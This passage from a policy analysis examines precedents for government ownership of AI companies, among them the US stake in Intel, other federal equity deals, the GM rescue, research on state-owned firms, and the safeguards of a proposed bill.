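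In other respects, the government gave up control. It agreed to treat Intel's obligations under its main grant agreement as discharged, as far as the law allowed, exchanging grant conditions for shares that it mostly can't vote as it likes. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), a senator complained that Intel had received the money without conditions to protect workers and taxpayers. Intel also announced that the government would have no board seat and no special access to information, so the stake doesn't test the theory that an owner sees more than a regulator.

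Court documents are good evidence that the government pressured Intel. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, describes Intel's notes of a call in which David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned the company's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary for the directors, Shapiro accepted their right to refuse but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board called the terms unattractive in its minutes, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

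The documents come from a lawsuit by Paisner, an Intel shareholder who is suing the directors, the Commerce Department and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the company's behalf. *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026) accuses the board of giving in to extortion. Intel's lawyers answer that the directors negotiated better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department says the law behind the grants allows such a deal. A judge will hear the case on December 10, 2026.

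Shapiro also suggested that Intel consider how the administration's support could help it, including with customers. Lutnick later asked other technology executives to consider Intel's chips. Within weeks of the deal, Nvidia agreed to a $5 billion partnership with Intel. Ma takes this as a sign of confidence in Intel's factories, but Nvidia may also have wanted to please the administration, because it decides which chips Nvidia can sell to China. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each motive mattered.

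Intel calls the government's ownership passive, but Tan sought its approval for a major decision. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026) reports that he called Lutnick in August 2026, before announcing a $15 billion share sale, and that Lutnick supported the idea. Chief executives often consult their largest shareholder, but few shareholders can also withhold grants. With that kind of power, a government that owned half of an AI company might not need to win many votes to influence it.

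The government's investment in Intel has made money, though much less than it had by the summer. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values the stake at about $61 billion on June 22, 2026, and $24 billion in early November. At the late November price, it was worth nearly $25 billion, or 2.8 times what the government had paid. The government could not have sold at the peak because the agreement barred any sale for the first year. The gain is weak evidence for public ownership, since Intel might have recovered just as well with the grants alone.

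### Mining companies, quantum computers and Nvidia

The government is owner, customer and regulator at the same time in other federal investments too. In July 2025, the Defense Department invested $400 million in MP Materials, which mines the rare earth metals used in magnets. The department could end up with 15 percent of the company, and it also agreed to buy everything a new magnet factory produces. The government took 5 percent of Lithium Americas and 5 percent of its Nevada mining project as part of a restructured loan.

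The government's 10 percent stake in Trilogy Metals, a Canadian company with copper deposits in Alaska, looks most like a regulatory favor. On the day the administration announced the investment in October 2025, Trump also ordered the approval of a road to the mining district, reversing the Biden administration's rejection. Trilogy's share price roughly tripled the next day. But Trump's first administration had approved the same road in 2020, when the government owned no shares, so he would probably have approved it again without the stake.

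According to Avi-Yonah, the government said in May 2026 that it would put $2 billion into nine quantum computing companies, including Rigetti and Quantinuum. This is the closest precedent for owning part of a whole AI industry, because some of the nine compete with one another. Avi-Yonah suspects the government mainly wants control, since quantum computers could break the encryption that protects the internet. It is too early to know whether the companies now compete less.

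Outsiders also have difficulty following these holdings. A Chinese financial site reported in July 2026 that several departments held the stakes and that no single public list existed (CFi.CN's *美国政府267亿投30家公司 英特尔持股已值420亿* (2026)). It added that the investments lacked the dedicated congressional oversight and regular reports that accompanied the 2008 rescues. The Sanders bill would be more transparent because it would require the Commission to publish its votes.

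The government can gain a financial interest in its own rules without buying shares. Axios' *Trump's drag on corporate America* (2025) reports that the government lifted export controls on Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025 only after the company agreed to hand over 15 percent of its revenue from chip sales in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called China a $50 billion opportunity. Sales on that scale would bring the government $7.5 billion, which gives officials a reason to allow exports they had restricted on security grounds.

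A president can also put pressure on a company's board when the government owns none of the company. The government is not known to own shares in Nvidia. In November 2026, Nvidia's directors reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO after he had resigned, days after rejecting his offer to return. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that Trump had called for the decision and took credit for it, saying, "Basically, I was represented at the board." In ABC News' *'I made the deal'* (2026), he also says he convinced the directors.

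Governments already put political pressure on AI companies, which weakens the claim that public shares would create it. Formal votes that the government had to publish might be preferable to officials' private phone calls. But owning shares wouldn't stop those calls, and it would give the government a financial interest in how the companies respond.

### General Motors

The government's earlier rescue of General Motors lasted long enough to show how it behaves as a majority owner. The Treasury put about $50 billion into the carmaker, owned 61 percent of it when it left bankruptcy in July 2009, and sold its last shares in December 2013. Avi-Yonah's article cites the rescue as a case where the government sold at a gain, but the Treasury got back only about $39 billion. It accepted the loss to prevent a collapse that could have eliminated many more jobs.

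The Obama administration promised to let GM's managers run the company and to vote only on major matters such as electing directors. It mostly kept that promise, but members of Congress intervened anyway. In 2009, Representative Barney Frank persuaded GM to delay closing a parts warehouse in his Massachusetts district. Congress also gave a right to arbitration to car dealers that GM wanted to drop.

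The clearest favor was a tax break. A company whose ownership changes can normally deduct only a limited part of its past losses from future profits. The Treasury, which writes many of the tax rules, announced that the limit would not apply when its own rescue investments caused the change. GM kept about $45 billion of past losses, enough to save roughly $16 billion in tax at the 35 percent rate then in force. J. Mark Ramseyer and Eric Rasmusen argued that the Treasury had no legal authority for the exemption. The exemption also raised the price the Treasury could get for its shares.

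Evidence of favors in safety regulation is much weaker. In 2010, federal officials put heavy pressure on Toyota, one of GM's main rivals, over cars that accelerated without warning. Some critics suspected the officials of helping GM. But Toyota admitted in 2014 that it had misled customers about the problem and paid $1.2 billion, so officials had good reason to investigate.

GM had sold millions of cars with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. The company later linked the fault to 124 deaths. Regulators decided not to open an investigation in 2007, before the government owned any GM shares, and again in 2010, when it was a shareholder. The first decision suggests that ownership was not the reason for the second. The recall began in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares. Owning a large stake for four years had apparently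 not helped the government discover a defect that some of GM's engineers knew about.

### State ownership and company performance

William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reviewed research on state-owned companies in *From State to Market* (2001) and concluded that private companies are usually more efficient and more profitable. Much of that research covers companies that governments fully controlled and later sold, such as telephone monopolies. It is therefore a poor guide to a 5 percent stake in OpenAI and only a rough guide to a 50 percent stake.

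Research on partial government stakes is more mixed. Ginka Borisova and colleagues (2015) found that companies with a government shareholder generally paid more to borrow, but paid less during a financial crisis. Lenders seem to fear political interference in ordinary years but expect the government to rescue the company in a crisis. Christof Beuselinck and colleagues (2017) found that European companies with some government ownership lost less of their value than other companies in the crisis of 2008 and 2009, and that the difference was larger in countries with less corruption.

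Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson found in *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015) that a company's share price typically rose when a sovereign wealth fund announced a purchase, but by less than when a private investor made a similar one. The gap was larger if the fund took a seat on the board, or if a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. Over the three years after a fund's purchase, the company's sales growth and return on assets fell.

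The rise in share prices is weak evidence about the Sanders bill, because those funds paid for their shares and chose companies they liked. The findings on board seats and government control are more relevant, and both count against the bill. Its fund would have directors at every company it held shares in, and probably little protection from the president. But many sovereign wealth funds invest abroad, in companies that their own governments don't regulate. Investors in an American AI company would also have to guess whether the government would protect the company or use it for other purposes, and the share price could move either way.

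### How well the safeguards would work

An independent board is the bill's main protection against political use of the shares, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* has probably weakened that protection. Even a fully independent Commission would solve only part of the problem, because the president and Congress would still make the rules for AI companies and answer to voters who received the fund's checks.

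Norway deals with a similar conflict at Equinor, its largest oil company, which is two-thirds state-owned. In 2004, the government moved safety supervision out of the agency that manages the country's oil resources and into a separate one. It has also moved its Equinor shares to a ministry that does not set oil policy. A fund for AI shares would need the same separation, and a rule against regulators telling the fund about upcoming decisions. Otherwise the fund could sell its shares before a strict new rule became public.

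Non-voting shares would keep officials out of the boardroom and remove most of the concern about common ownership. The government would still have a financial conflict of interest, because a rule that cost a half-owner $150 billion would cost it the same amount with or without votes. An owner without votes might rely more on regulation, since it would have no other way to protect its investment.

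Spreading the government's ownership across many small holdings would do more to reduce the conflict of interest. The government already gains from AI companies' profits through taxes, and a fund that owned 5 percent of each company would add little to that interest. If the fund also owned part of the rest of the economy, it would gain when cheaper AI raised the profits of banks and retailers, so it would have less reason to oppose an antitrust case. Norway's oil fund comes close to this and avoids most of the conflict, since it holds only small stakes in foreign companies that other governments regulate. For AI, the drawback is that small stakes bring in less money and few votes.

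The bill's ban on bailouts only stops the Commission from spending the fund's money to save a failing company. Congress could still use other money or repeal the ban. The fund would also make a rescue more tempting. If a company worth $1 trillion were about to fail, the public could lose $500 billion in shares, and a $50 billion loan from the Treasury might look cheap by comparison.
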